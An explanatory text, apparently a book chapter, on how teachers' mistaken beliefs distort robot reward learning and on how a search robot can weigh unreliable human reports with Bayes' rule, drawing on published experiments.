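With p = 0, b must be at least 4. With p = 1/3, the lower bound on b is −32, so her choice is no evidence that she likes long routes. The bound reaches zero at p = 3.7%, so even a small exaggerated risk can mislead the learner.

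The robot's resulting behaviour depends on which rewards the learner can represent. If the learner can only adjust the penalty for each step, it has to set that penalty to zero, and the robot will waste steps even in corridors with no cliff nearby. If it can penalise nearness to edges, the robot will avoid edges that are safe. Lowering the rationality parameter β doesn't help, because it can't change which path the true rewards favour.

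The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the tile is slippery but she believes it is firm, she will choose the short path. A learner that knows about the one-in-three chance can explain this choice only by concluding that she loses at most 4 points in a fall, instead of 100.

If many people share the same false belief, adding more teachers won't average it out. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. People who steer a heavy robot arm might all brake too late for this reason.

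### A randomised test with slippery ground

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether feedback follows beliefs in this way. They had 211 people plan walks for a cartoon elf, who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The point values and chance of slipping in the example above come from their maps.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see either dry grass or ice. Participants next read a randomly assigned text that described the ground as either stable or extremely slippery near the edges. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely the elf was to slip on a path along an edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two paths, corrected a planned path by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and forced a new plan, much like an off switch. They never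 saw the elf walk the planned paths, so they couldn't find out whether the ground was slippery.

The researchers scored the feedback by how closely it matched the paths of a planner that assumes slippery rather than firm ground. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the main result.

| Effect | Dry grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| "Stable" text on the perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
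| One standard deviation more perceived risk, on feedback | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| "Stable" text on feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| "Stable" text on feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two, so perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the text's effect with grass and about a third with ice. Some of the remainder may come from people who took the text as a hint about which path the researchers wanted, although the text only described the ground. A single five-point rating is also a crude measure of a belief, so it may have missed part of the belief's influence.

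The researchers randomised the text but not the belief, so a cautious person might both expect more slips and prefer longer paths. They reduced this problem by adjusting for a risk rating and a path that each participant gave before reading the text.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so developers shouldn't expect to avoid the effects of false beliefs by switching from comparisons to corrections. However, 97% of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, their average age was 20, and the two texts described extremes that are rare in a real kitchen. The researchers also didn't train a learner on the feedback, so their experiment is good evidence that beliefs shape feedback, but it doesn't measure how much worse a robot would perform as a result.

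### Beliefs about what the robot can do

A teacher can understand a robot's surroundings and still misjudge its abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

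People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person from the good-drive group about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the videos had no effect. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. Attention checks removed more than 40% of the 259 participants, leaving 46 per group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary raters could be smaller or larger.

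These people weren't necessarily making a mistake. A car that can't hold its lane shouldn't copy a fast drive along a cliff, however well that drive went. The regret formula from the previous section assumes that the robot will act as well as possible after each step. Dandekar and colleagues instead use the behaviour the rater expects from the robot. They argue that raters should ideally judge by what the robot will be able to do after training.

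They used simulated raters and a robot on a small grid with cliffs to test how wrong expectations affect the robot's performance. When the robot executed every move correctly, it averaged 7.9 points if raters expected this, but only 3.5 if they assumed that 10% of its moves were random. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.4 with raters who knew this and −8.5 with raters who assumed perfect execution. But with 10% random moves, the robot did better when raters assumed perfect execution (3.1) than when they knew the truth (1.5). In this grid, underestimating the robot's reliability did more harm than overestimating it.

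### How the robot's record changes its teachers

Methods that learn from corrections commonly assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a serious mistake, that they can tell when it is, and that they weigh the precision of a correction against the physical effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested all three assumptions in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised a robot arm while it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm elsewhere at any time. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and 75% for the rest. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from them, although it followed a script.

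The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and overlook its mistakes. They reported the reverse:

| | Robot succeeds 25% of the time | Robot succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt, which would resemble a contrast effect. But the rows of the table don't fit together. The poorer robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people let 11.3% of those pass, that makes about 5 failures, next to at most 16 uncorrected successes. Failures should then make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts, not 4.1%. (Averaging person by person could lower the figure, but not below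 8.5%.)

If we swap the two column headings, the first two rows imply 3.7% and 8.6% for the third, close to the published 4.1% and 7.1%. A mix-up of the two groups somewhere in the analysis would explain this. If that happened, the original expectation was right, and people do overlook the mistakes of a robot that usually succeeds.

The robot's record affected when people stepped in, whichever direction is correct, so learning methods shouldn't assume a fixed threshold for intervening. People also corrected one robot about a second sooner than the other when the arm took the shortest route or exaggerated its movement to reveal its goal early. Revealing the goal early didn't significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was necessary, but with ten people per condition, the study could have missed a benefit. More physical effort was weakly associated with more precise corrections,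 a relationship that learning methods assume.

These errors matter most when a learning system treats the absence of a correction as approval. Suppose operators miss 10% of failures and never interrupt a success. About 3% of the uncorrected attempts are failures if the robot fails a quarter of the time, and 23% if it fails three quarters of the time. A project team can measure its operators' miss rate by having the robot fail harmlessly on purpose and counting how many of those failures the operators miss.

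People may also withhold feedback deliberately. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. Participants wanted to step in when the behaviour conflicted with their own idea of the task or of the robot's progress. Some chose to withhold feedback so that the robot could work things out for itself. These were written answers about imagined teaching, but they show that people can stay silent because they want the robot to keep trying, as well as because they approve of what it did.

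A robot's mistakes also change the kind of feedback people give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed online participants videos of a robot arm making a salad. In some videos it spilled onions, poured from an empty cup or added dishwasher pods. One group of 32 people had to choose between rating the robot good or bad and telling it which way to move. After an error, they gave more instructions, marked a shorter stretch of the video and took longer to give feedback. Another group of 30 wrote comments in their own words. They wrote more after errors but didn't take significantly longer.

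The kind of feedback people choose can be informative. People used the plain "bad" rating more for the dishwasher pods than for the other errors, and one explained that the robot lacked a concept and that a series of movements couldn't teach it. Some people encouraged the robot after a failure, with comments like "you'll get it next time". A learner that scores comments by their tone could wrongly count this as approval of the failed grasp.

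A robot can change how people teach it even when it isn't learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on human-robot teaching. In some of the experiments, the robot's behaviour was fixed, but its gaze and responsiveness gave people the impression that it was learning, and they exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing. A robot later trained on recordings of those demonstrations may copy the exaggeration.

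Choosing teachers with the right background may not avoid these problems. For *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 passers-by in a university building to rate short stretches of two simulated robot tasks. Judged against a reward function learned from expert demonstrations, people's ratings had the right sign (positive, neutral or negative) 52% of the time on average. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with robot experience and 0.16 with a relevant education. With 46 people, the 95% confidence interval for the larger correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.50, so there may be no relationship.

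Fang and colleagues also trained a model to predict each rating on the five-point scale. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 56% when it received the rater's questionnaire answers as well as the reward. But they split the data by rating, not by person, so the same people appeared in both training and testing. The model could have used the answers to tell individuals apart and learn their habits. The result is a reason to record who gave each rating, but it doesn't show that a questionnaire can identify good teachers in advance.

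### Asking about beliefs and correcting them

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe before they give feedback. If the person choosing between the cliff paths says she expects to slip one time in three, the learner can put p = 1/3 into the formula and will no longer infer a preference for long routes. Asking takes a few seconds per scene, but the answer has to be precise enough for the calculation. A five-point scale probably won't separate a belief of 2% from one of 10%, and the explanation for her choice changes between those two values. Shaheen and colleagues measured beliefs but didn't test whether a learner improves when it receives them.

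A project can also correct the mistaken belief. In the elf experiment, a few lines of text changed the perceived risk by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. But people's earlier impressions still predicted their later ratings, so the team should ask them again after giving the information. Letting people watch the robot may not be enough. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious teacher may always stop the robot before it reaches the edge, and so never learn that the edge is safe.

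To correct raters' beliefs about a robot's ability, Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about its known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. The recordings should be representative, because showing only successes or only crashes would bias the raters' answers. This advice conflicts somewhat with their own ideal, since current behaviour understates what the robot will be able to do after training. A rater who has just watched it drop three glasses may prefer more caution than it will soon need. Repeating the demonstration as the robot improves reduces this problem.

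A warm-up should also help teachers, because participants in the shape-sorting experiment missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. A project could then test whether teachers understand the robot before using their feedback. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which people learn how a robot behaves and then predict its actions in places they haven't seen. For the laundry robot, a teacher might predict which of ten garments it will fail to grip.

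### Showing what the robot has learned

People giving demonstrations usually can't see what the learner has inferred from them. In an online study for *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a simulated learner to sort objects into bins. Some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin of the same shape. Before each demonstration took effect, the learner showed its guess by moving towards the bin it expected the teacher to choose.

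The benefit depended on what was wrong with the learner. One version began with a strong expectation that everything went in the nearest bin. When people could see this, they gave it more examples of the shape rule and it learned better. Another version had no such expectation, and people judged its progress more accurately but didn't teach it better. A third couldn't represent shape. People gave it more examples of the shape rule, which it could never learn, and its performance fell, but they understood its limits more accurately. Everyone first taught without the signal, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

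The researchers then repeated the task with a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. Only nine of 17 students understood the signal. Others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding. The signal improved the robot's learning only when the student had understood it. Explaining the signal in a sentence at the start would be an easy precaution.

The robot can also say which part of the task it is unsure about. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at 10 cm, 45 cm and 25 cm. She may not care about the distance, or she may have been too busy with the cup to control it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem by giving every feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

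P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that value. As with a single β, the robot can infer only the product βᵢθᵢ from the demonstrations.

Their method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with how much it varies for simulated robots that either pursue the feature or ignore it. A language model helps exclude features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. The learner then gives the old and new demonstrations different weights for each feature.

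In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative extra demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after watching the robot. But asking about a preference might also create it, because someone who had never thought about the laptop may now feel that she ought to avoid it. Telling people that "it doesn't matter" is an acceptable answer would help.

### Estimating the belief and the reward together

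When nobody can ask the teacher what she believes, the learner can try to infer it from her actions. A single choice isn't enough. In the cliff formula, a belief of 1/3 with no liking for long paths fits the choice as well as a belief of zero with a liking of 4 points, and so do many combinations in between. Seeing her repeat the choice doesn't help the learner tell which is right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this problem is general.

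Reddy and colleagues get round it by starting with tasks whose reward is known:

1. The person performs several tasks with a stated goal, such as steering to a marked spot.
2. The learner finds the beliefs about the controls under which her actions would make the most sense.
3. It keeps those beliefs fixed and uses them to infer what she wants in a new task.

Step 2 needs more than one training task. If the only goal is the marked spot, the learner can explain every action by assuming the person expects any movement to take her there. Tasks with different goals rule out this explanation. The learner can also start by assuming that the person's beliefs are close to reality.

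When simulated people had false beliefs, the usual method inferred the wrong reward, while this one inferred the right reward accurately. The researchers also had 12 people play a game in which they land a spacecraft. The beliefs the method inferred explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and software could use those beliefs to help players land. The method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, so it suits a teacher with a settled misunderstanding better than one who is still learning.

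Comparisons allow another approach. The regret formula has a weakness here, because a learner that uses it has to assume that the rater's beliefs are correct. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead give each clip the score

score = sum of the rewards in the clip + V(last situation)

V is what the rater expects to gain after the clip ends, whether or not she is right. The learner estimates V separately from the rewards, so V can account for a false belief about the future. In a test, two simulated raters wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

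It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. Matching the endpoints is easy, but it removes only the effect of beliefs about what happens after the clip. For example, both cliff paths end at the goal, but someone who thinks the edge is slippery may still reject the short one because it seems risky.

To test for beliefs about risks within a clip, a project can choose scenes where the belief makes no difference. If the householder also prefers the longer way between two carpeted rooms, she may simply like the longer way. If she takes the short way there and avoids only the tiles, a belief about the tiles is the better explanation. A few such scenes could be more informative to the learner than hundreds more corrections in the kitchen.

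All these calculations assume that the robot's model of the world is correct and the person's is wrong. But the householder may have just seen someone mop the floor, so the robot should test its grip on the tiles without carrying glasses before the project treats her detour as a misunderstanding.

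## Weighing what people in the field report

A search robot is looking for a missing patient in a hospital. Its map divides the building into ten areas, and at the start each has a 10% chance of containing the patient. A porter who sits by one of the entrances then says, "The person went into the east wing." When a missing patient really is in the east wing, this porter reports it 80% of the time. When the patient is elsewhere, he mistakes someone else for them and reports it anyway 20% of the time. The robot's operator may conclude that the patient is 80% likely to be in the east wing, but Bayes' rule gives a much lower figure:

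(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

In 100 searches like this one, the patient is in the east wing 10 times, and the porter reports it in 8 of them. In the other 90 searches he reports it by mistake 18 times, so only 8 of his 26 reports are true.

The operator's mistake doesn't change where the robot searches first, because the east wing is the likeliest area at either figure, but it can keep the robot there longer. Suppose that one sweep of an area has a 70% chance of finding a patient who is there, and that the robot always searches the likeliest area next. It moves on after two failed sweeps of the east wing if it starts from 31%, and after three if it starts from 80%. If it treats the porter's report as certain, it will keep searching the east wing however many sweeps fail.

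### How people use weak evidence

Psychologists have known for half a century that people give too little weight to the reliability of evidence. In one experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973), people read five short sketches of schoolboys, supposedly written by a counsellor. For each boy, they ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them in graduate school years later. The researchers told 55 people that students like them got about 55% of such predictions right, and told another 50 that the figure was about 27%.

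The second group should have relied less on the sketches and more on how many students each subject has. But their rankings matched those numbers hardly any better (an average correlation of 0.16, against 0.13 in the first group). They gave their first choices a 56% chance of being right, compared with 70% in the first group, but this was still twice the success rate they had just heard.

Another experiment used descriptions of engineers and lawyers. One group of 85 people heard that the descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group of 86 heard the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, if someone in the first group judges a 50% chance that a description is of an engineer, someone in the second group should judge the chance to be 84% for the same description. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

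Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of these descriptions to reveal nothing about the man's profession, and the typical answer to it was 50% in both groups. With no description, people correctly answered 30% or 70%, so when given a worthless one they ignored information they otherwise used properly. Similarly, an operator who sensibly sends the robot to the busiest wards first may overlook those wards after hearing a vague remark. The study also offered a bonus for matching a panel of "highly accurate" experts, which may have led people to think the descriptions were more informative than they were.

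People seem to discount evidence that looks different in kind from what they are predicting, but to overlook how unreliable evidence is. When people predicted students' grades from a test of concentration, they knew that the results changed with mood and sleep, yet their predictions varied almost as widely as those of people who thought the scores were grades. People who used a test of sense of humour made more moderate predictions, though still not moderate enough. A report such as "the person went into the east wing" has the form of an answer, so an operator may accept it without discounting it. She would probably be warier of "he used to like the canteen".

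In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a more general pattern, in which people focus on the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and neglect its weight (how credible it is). Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, whose strength is its warmth and whose weight depends on the writer's credibility. The theory predicts that people will be overconfident when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot. Griffin and Tversky found both errors in games of chance, where strength was the share of draws that favoured one answer and weight was the number of draws. They also found the pattern in answers to general-knowledge questions and in predictions of how people would behave.

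The number of witnesses can mislead an operator. Suppose the patient is equally likely to have gone east or west, and passers-by are right 60% of the time, independently of one another. If four out of five say east, the chance that he went east is 77%. It is also 77% if 10 out of 17 say east, because east leads by three reports in both cases and only the lead matters. An operator who goes by the share of witnesses who say east will be much surer in the first case.

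### Reports that pass through several hands

Most reports pass through more than one person before they reach a robot. The porter sees somebody and tells the operator, who types it in. Suppose the operator enters the message correctly 90% of the time and enters the opposite otherwise. The combined hit rate is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The chance that the patient is in the east wing falls from 31% to 24%.

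Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, describes two shortcuts that people may take instead of this calculation. In the "as if" shortcut, they treat a report as if its source were perfectly reliable. In the "best guess" shortcut, they settle on the most likely version of events and largely ignore the others, though they may lower their final estimate a little. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) also studied this second shortcut in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. An operator who takes the porter's sighting as fact and allows only for typing errors would arrive at 50% instead of 24%.

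Johnson tested 22 soldiers who had just trained as interpreters of military images. They had to judge which of two urns a sample of balls came from. One urn held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue, in mirrored proportions. Agents reported the colours of the sampled balls, and the soldiers knew exactly how often each agent told the truth, from 60% to 100% of the time. The soldiers nearly always picked the right urn, but the odds they gave were generally too cautious, except with the least reliable agent, where they were generally too confident.

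Twenty of the 21 soldiers in the analysis said they had used the same rule. They multiplied the odds for a single ball by the lead of one colour over the other, and then by the agent's reliability. Suppose an urn holds 95 red balls and 5 blue, and an agent who is right 60% of the time reports one red ball. The rule gives odds of 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 to 1 in favour of that urn, but the correct odds are 0.59/0.41, or 1.4 to 1. If the agent were right only half the time, the report would be worthless, but the rule would still give odds of 9.5 to 1.

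The rule errs in the other direction with good sources. If a perfectly reliable agent reports five red balls out of five, the correct odds are about 2.5 million to 1, but the rule gives 95 to 1. Distrust of sources can't be the main reason people are too cautious, because the soldiers fell furthest short of the correct odds when the agents were most reliable. Excessive caution is less harmful here, since odds of 95 to 1 would send a robot to the same place as the correct odds.

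Johnson cites earlier experiments in which people failed to recognize that an unreliable source should reduce the value of strong evidence more than that of weak evidence. If a source is right 80% of the time, evidence worth 3 to 1 falls to 1.9 to 1, while evidence worth 19 to 1 falls to 3.3 to 1. A dramatic claim from a doubtful witness, such as having found the patient's wristband in the east wing, should therefore be discounted more than a routine sighting.

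People may not learn from experience to ignore a bad source. In a memory experiment by Jaeger (2012), hints that were right 75% of the time improved people's answers, and hints that were right half the time made no difference. People still treated the hints as potentially useful when only 25% of them were right. They also seem to have used hints from both good and bad sources only when they were unsure of their own memory, so they may have underused the good source.

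These were laboratory tasks with students and soldiers, and no robot took part. But a robot's software can contain the same shortcuts. The drone-scheduling system gives priority zero to every map cell that a language model leaves off its list, so it treats the model's reading of the clues as certain for that round. Using a language model to turn radio messages into database entries also adds a step with its own error rate.

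### Combining reports with the robot's own sensors

A human-sensor model lets the robot treat a person's report like a reading from one more instrument. *HARPS* combines the two sources with this formula:

p(x | r, h) ∝ p(x) · p(r | x) · p(h | x)

Here x is a possible location, r is the reading from the robot's own sensor and h is the person's report. If the porter's report has raised the probability for the east wing to 31% and the robot then sweeps the wing without finding anyone, the probability falls to 0.31 × 0.3 / (0.31 × 0.3 + 0.69), or about 12%.

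To compute p(h | x) for a phrase, the robot needs a model of which places the phrase covers. In *HARPS*, the operator draws a region on the map and names it, for example "Pond". Software then calculates how likely someone would be to describe a target at each point on the map as near the pond, or north of it. These probabilities change gradually across the map, so a target just outside the region still has some chance of being called "near".

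*HARPS* also accounts for each person's accuracy and availability. The model treats all wrong answers as equally likely, so when the correct answer is "east", a person is as likely to say "west" by mistake as "north-east". The researchers acknowledge this is a simplification.

The formula also assumes that, for any given location, the person's errors are independent of the sensor's. This is doubtful when the operator is watching the robot's own camera, as operators could in *HARPS*. If poor light makes the robot's detector mistake a laundry trolley for a patient, the operator may make the same mistake, and the robot would then count one bad image as two pieces of evidence.

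A person can also describe something that has nothing to do with the search, as when the porter sees another patient in the same kind of gown. Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, built a method for this problem. For a single target, the robot keeps a mixture of its old belief and the belief it would hold if the report were genuine:

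new belief = γ × old belief + (1 − γ) × belief updated with the report

γ = (f/H) / (f/H + (1 − f) × m)

γ is the probability that the report refers to no real target. f is the share of the person's reports that do so, H is the number of statements the person could have made, and m is how probable this statement was, on the robot's old belief, if it is genuine.

Suppose there are ten possible statements, one for each area of the hospital, and a fifth of all reports concern the wrong person. Suppose also that reports about the right person always name the right area. If the robot gave the reported area a 10% chance beforehand, γ, the probability that the report concerns the wrong person, is 20%. If it gave the area only a 1% chance, γ rises to 71%, because a surprising report is more likely to be a mistake. This makes sense as long as the robot's earlier belief is sound. In one of the paper's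 simulated searches, the robot gave one false report a γ of only 12% because the report agreed with its existing belief, while another false report got 41%.

Wakayama and Ahmed tested the method with a simulated rover that had to find four rocks on Mars. A simulated astronaut sent it reports, of which 10% or 20% were false, depending on which camera the astronaut was using. They compared five ways of handling the reports, with 20 searches each:

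| What the rover did with the reports | Searches that found all four rocks | Average number of rocks found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trusted every report | 0 | 1.4 |
| Kept only the likeliest explanation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Gave each possible explanation a fixed weight | 14 | 3.4 |
| Recalculated the weights for each report | 19 | 3.95 |

A rover that trusted every report did worse than one with no human help. The methods in the second and third rows resemble the "as if" and "best guess" shortcuts. Both did badly because once a false report had removed nearly all the probability from a rock's true position, later evidence could not restore it. When the rover that kept only the most likely explanation succeeded, it travelled 113 metres on average, against 143 for the full method, so the shortcut saves time when the first guess is right.

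The astronaut in these tests was a program that made errors at fixed rates. Real people make several errors in a row when they are tired or have misread the map, and nobody has shown that the method works as well with human reports.

### Questions and volunteered remarks

A robot can wait for people to volunteer information, or it can ask them. The advantage of asking is that a "no" is also informative. If the porter answers "no" to a question about the east wing, the probability that the patient is there drops from 10% to 2.7%. If he says nothing, he may not have seen the patient or may not have noticed that anyone was looking.

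Burks, Loefgren and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search*, compared answers to a robot's questions with volunteered statements, using real robots in a mock-up of a house. One small wheeled robot, the cop, chased another, the robber, through the rooms. A person watching security cameras could answer the cop's questions, such as "Is the robber in the kitchen?", volunteer statements, or do both. The cop caught the robber in every run, but it tended to be quicker when the person answered its questions, with or without volunteered statements, than when the person only volunteered statements. On the first of two floor plans, volunteered statements alone were better than no help.

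In one run, the robber crossed a camera's view on its way from the study to the kitchen, and the person then mistakenly made a series of false statements. The cop's belief shifted quickly from a vague but reasonable estimate to a wrong one. Later the person used views from the hallway camera and the cop's own camera to report correctly that the robber had entered the dining room, which corrected the belief. The belief could recover because the software had never completely ruled out the other rooms. The initial shift may have been so fast because the software counted several statements based on one mistaken sighting as separate evidence, so that each one increased the error.

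Going by the paper's counts, there were about 20 runs, apparently with a single operator. The cop's planning software also worked on the assumption that its questions would be answered, which favoured the condition where they were. The result is therefore more a demonstration than a user study.

The later *HARPS* study had 36 participants and found the opposite order. Each person watched through seven cameras and helped a simulated drone find a moving target in three searches of up to 15 minutes. The drone caught the target in 28 of 36 searches when people could only answer its questions, in 32 when they could only volunteer information, and in 35 when they could do both. Without a person, it succeeded in 19 of 40 runs, or 47.5% (the paper also gives 45.5%, which isn't possible with 40 runs). The researchers compared each kind of help with no help but didn't compare the kinds with each other,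 and the four-search difference between answering and volunteering could easily be chance.

The two studies also differ in how well the questions worked. The drone's questions came at unpredictable times, and some participants said the questions were hard to notice. On average, participants answered only 57% of them. A project that relies on questions should therefore measure how many are answered. Each study supports letting people do both, and neither gives a firm reason to choose one over the other.

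Some *HARPS* participants also tried to direct the drone instead of telling it what they saw. One knowingly reported the wrong location for the target to steer the drone away from a town where it kept wasting time. People who did badly had often tried to direct the drone. The robot's interface could offer a separate command, such as "search here next", so that people can redirect the robot without making a false report. An inaccurate report can still be useful. Another participant placed the target in the wrong region, but the drone flew that way, asked further questions and caught it.

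### Estimating how reliable each source is

The remedy that follows most directly from Bayes' rule is to measure each source's hit rate and false-alarm rate. In the hospital, the false-alarm rate matters more because the patient is usually somewhere else. If the porter's hit rate rose from 80% to 95%, the probability for the east wing would rise only from 31% to 35%. If his false-alarm rate fell from 20% to 5% instead, that probability would rise to 64%.

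The project can't calculate these rates from a log of past reports alone. If it records only the porter's reports and whether they were true, it will find that about 31% were. That is the result Bayes' rule gives for this hospital, and it would be wrong to put it back into the formula as a hit rate. To find the hit rate, the project has to look at all the occasions when a patient was in the east wing, including those when the porter noticed nothing. The robot should therefore also record "no" answers and where the patient eventually turned up.

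Hit rates estimated from short records are imprecise. A rate of 80% based on 20 occasions has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If a new porter has spotted three patients out of three, one common solution is to start him off with the average record for porters, say 8 hits out of 10, and add his own. His estimated hit rate is then 11 out of 13, or 85%, rather than 100%. When nobody finds out where the patient was, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate each person's rates from how their reports agree with other people's, provided that they err independently.

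Each report should also record who saw the event, when they saw it, how they knew and who passed it on. The simulated astronaut's false reports were twice as common with the drone's camera as with the rover's, and a real witness may be reliable at five metres but not at fifty. The time matters because people move. If a patient has a 5% chance each minute of wandering into another area, the porter's 31% will fall to 22% after ten minutes. Accounts written after an accident need the same details.

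Once the rates are in the database, software can calculate the probability that a report is true. Johnson and Halpin described Bayesian models of chained inference as a possible basis for tools to help army intelligence analysts. The soldiers in Johnson's experiment knew the exact reliability of every agent and still misused it, so showing an operator the porter's record next to his report will probably not be enough, and the screen should show the calculated probability of 31%.

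### Grades and confidence

Intelligence services often grade a report instead of calculating its rates. The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, grades the source with a letter, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and the content with a number, from 1 for confirmed to 5 for improbable. F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means the same for the content. A report graded B4 has doubtful content from a usually reliable source. Separate grades are a good idea because even a trustworthy porter can report something unlikely, and a stranger's report may be correct.

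The grades are harder to use in a robot. A letter has no agreed probability, and it doesn't distinguish a witness who misses patients from one who reports patients who aren't there. The best content grade goes to reports that other sources confirm, so a rumour can get a 1 if other sources repeat it. Also, if a grader marks down the porter's report because the patient was unlikely to be in the east wing, and the robot then multiplies by its 10% starting probability, the calculation counts that low probability against the report twice.

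Letter grades may also do little to change people's judgments. Kahneman and Tversky's participants heard that predictions like theirs were right only 27% of the time, and still based their rankings on the sketches. A letter may have no more effect than that explicit percentage. Grades are therefore most useful for grouping sources, so that the project can measure how often sources with grade B, for example, were right and give the robot those figures.

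Asking witnesses how sure they are adds information, but the robot shouldn't take their answers at face value. Listeners often take confidence as a sign of reliability, and a confident witness may simply have a confident manner. The project can find out from past searches what the porter's words are worth. Suppose his record looks like this:

| What the porter says | When the patient is in the east wing | When the patient is elsewhere | Resulting chance of east wing |
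|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure I saw him" | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| "I think I saw him" | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| "No" | 20% | 80% | 2.7% |

The first two rows add up to the hit rate of 80% and the false-alarm rate of 20%. If the robot treated both kinds of sighting alike, it would give each 31%, which is too low for one and too high for the other.

This works only if the porter's confidence varies with his accuracy. Tversky distinguishes calibration, how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, from resolution, the ability to tell true cases from false ones. A witness who says "90% sure" every time and is right 60% of the time has poor calibration, which the project can correct by reading her 90% as 60%. But it still can't tell from her stated confidence which of her reports are correct. Estimating the table also takes far more data than estimating a single pair of rates, so a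 project may have to pool the records of similar witnesses.

### Finding copies

Suppose a nurse reports that she also saw the patient enter the east wing. If she has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the porter and saw it independently, the odds rise fourfold again, from 4:9 to 16:9, and the probability goes from 31% to 64%. But if the second entry is the porter's report logged again, the probability should stay at 31%, and a robot that treats the copy as independent will wrongly raise it to 64%.

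The nurse's report may also be only partly independent of the porter's. Perhaps there is an even chance that she is repeating what the porter told her and didn't look for herself. Once the porter has said "east wing", she will say the same with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the patient is there, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if not. Her report multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to 40%.

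People are bad at noticing this problem because agreement makes them more confident. Kahneman and Tversky point out that sources agree most when they are closely related, but that related sources together predict less well than unrelated sources of the same quality. The opposite mistake is to give independent sources too little weight. If the porter and the nurse were independent witnesses, the right estimate would be 64%, but someone who averaged their evidence would stay at 31%.

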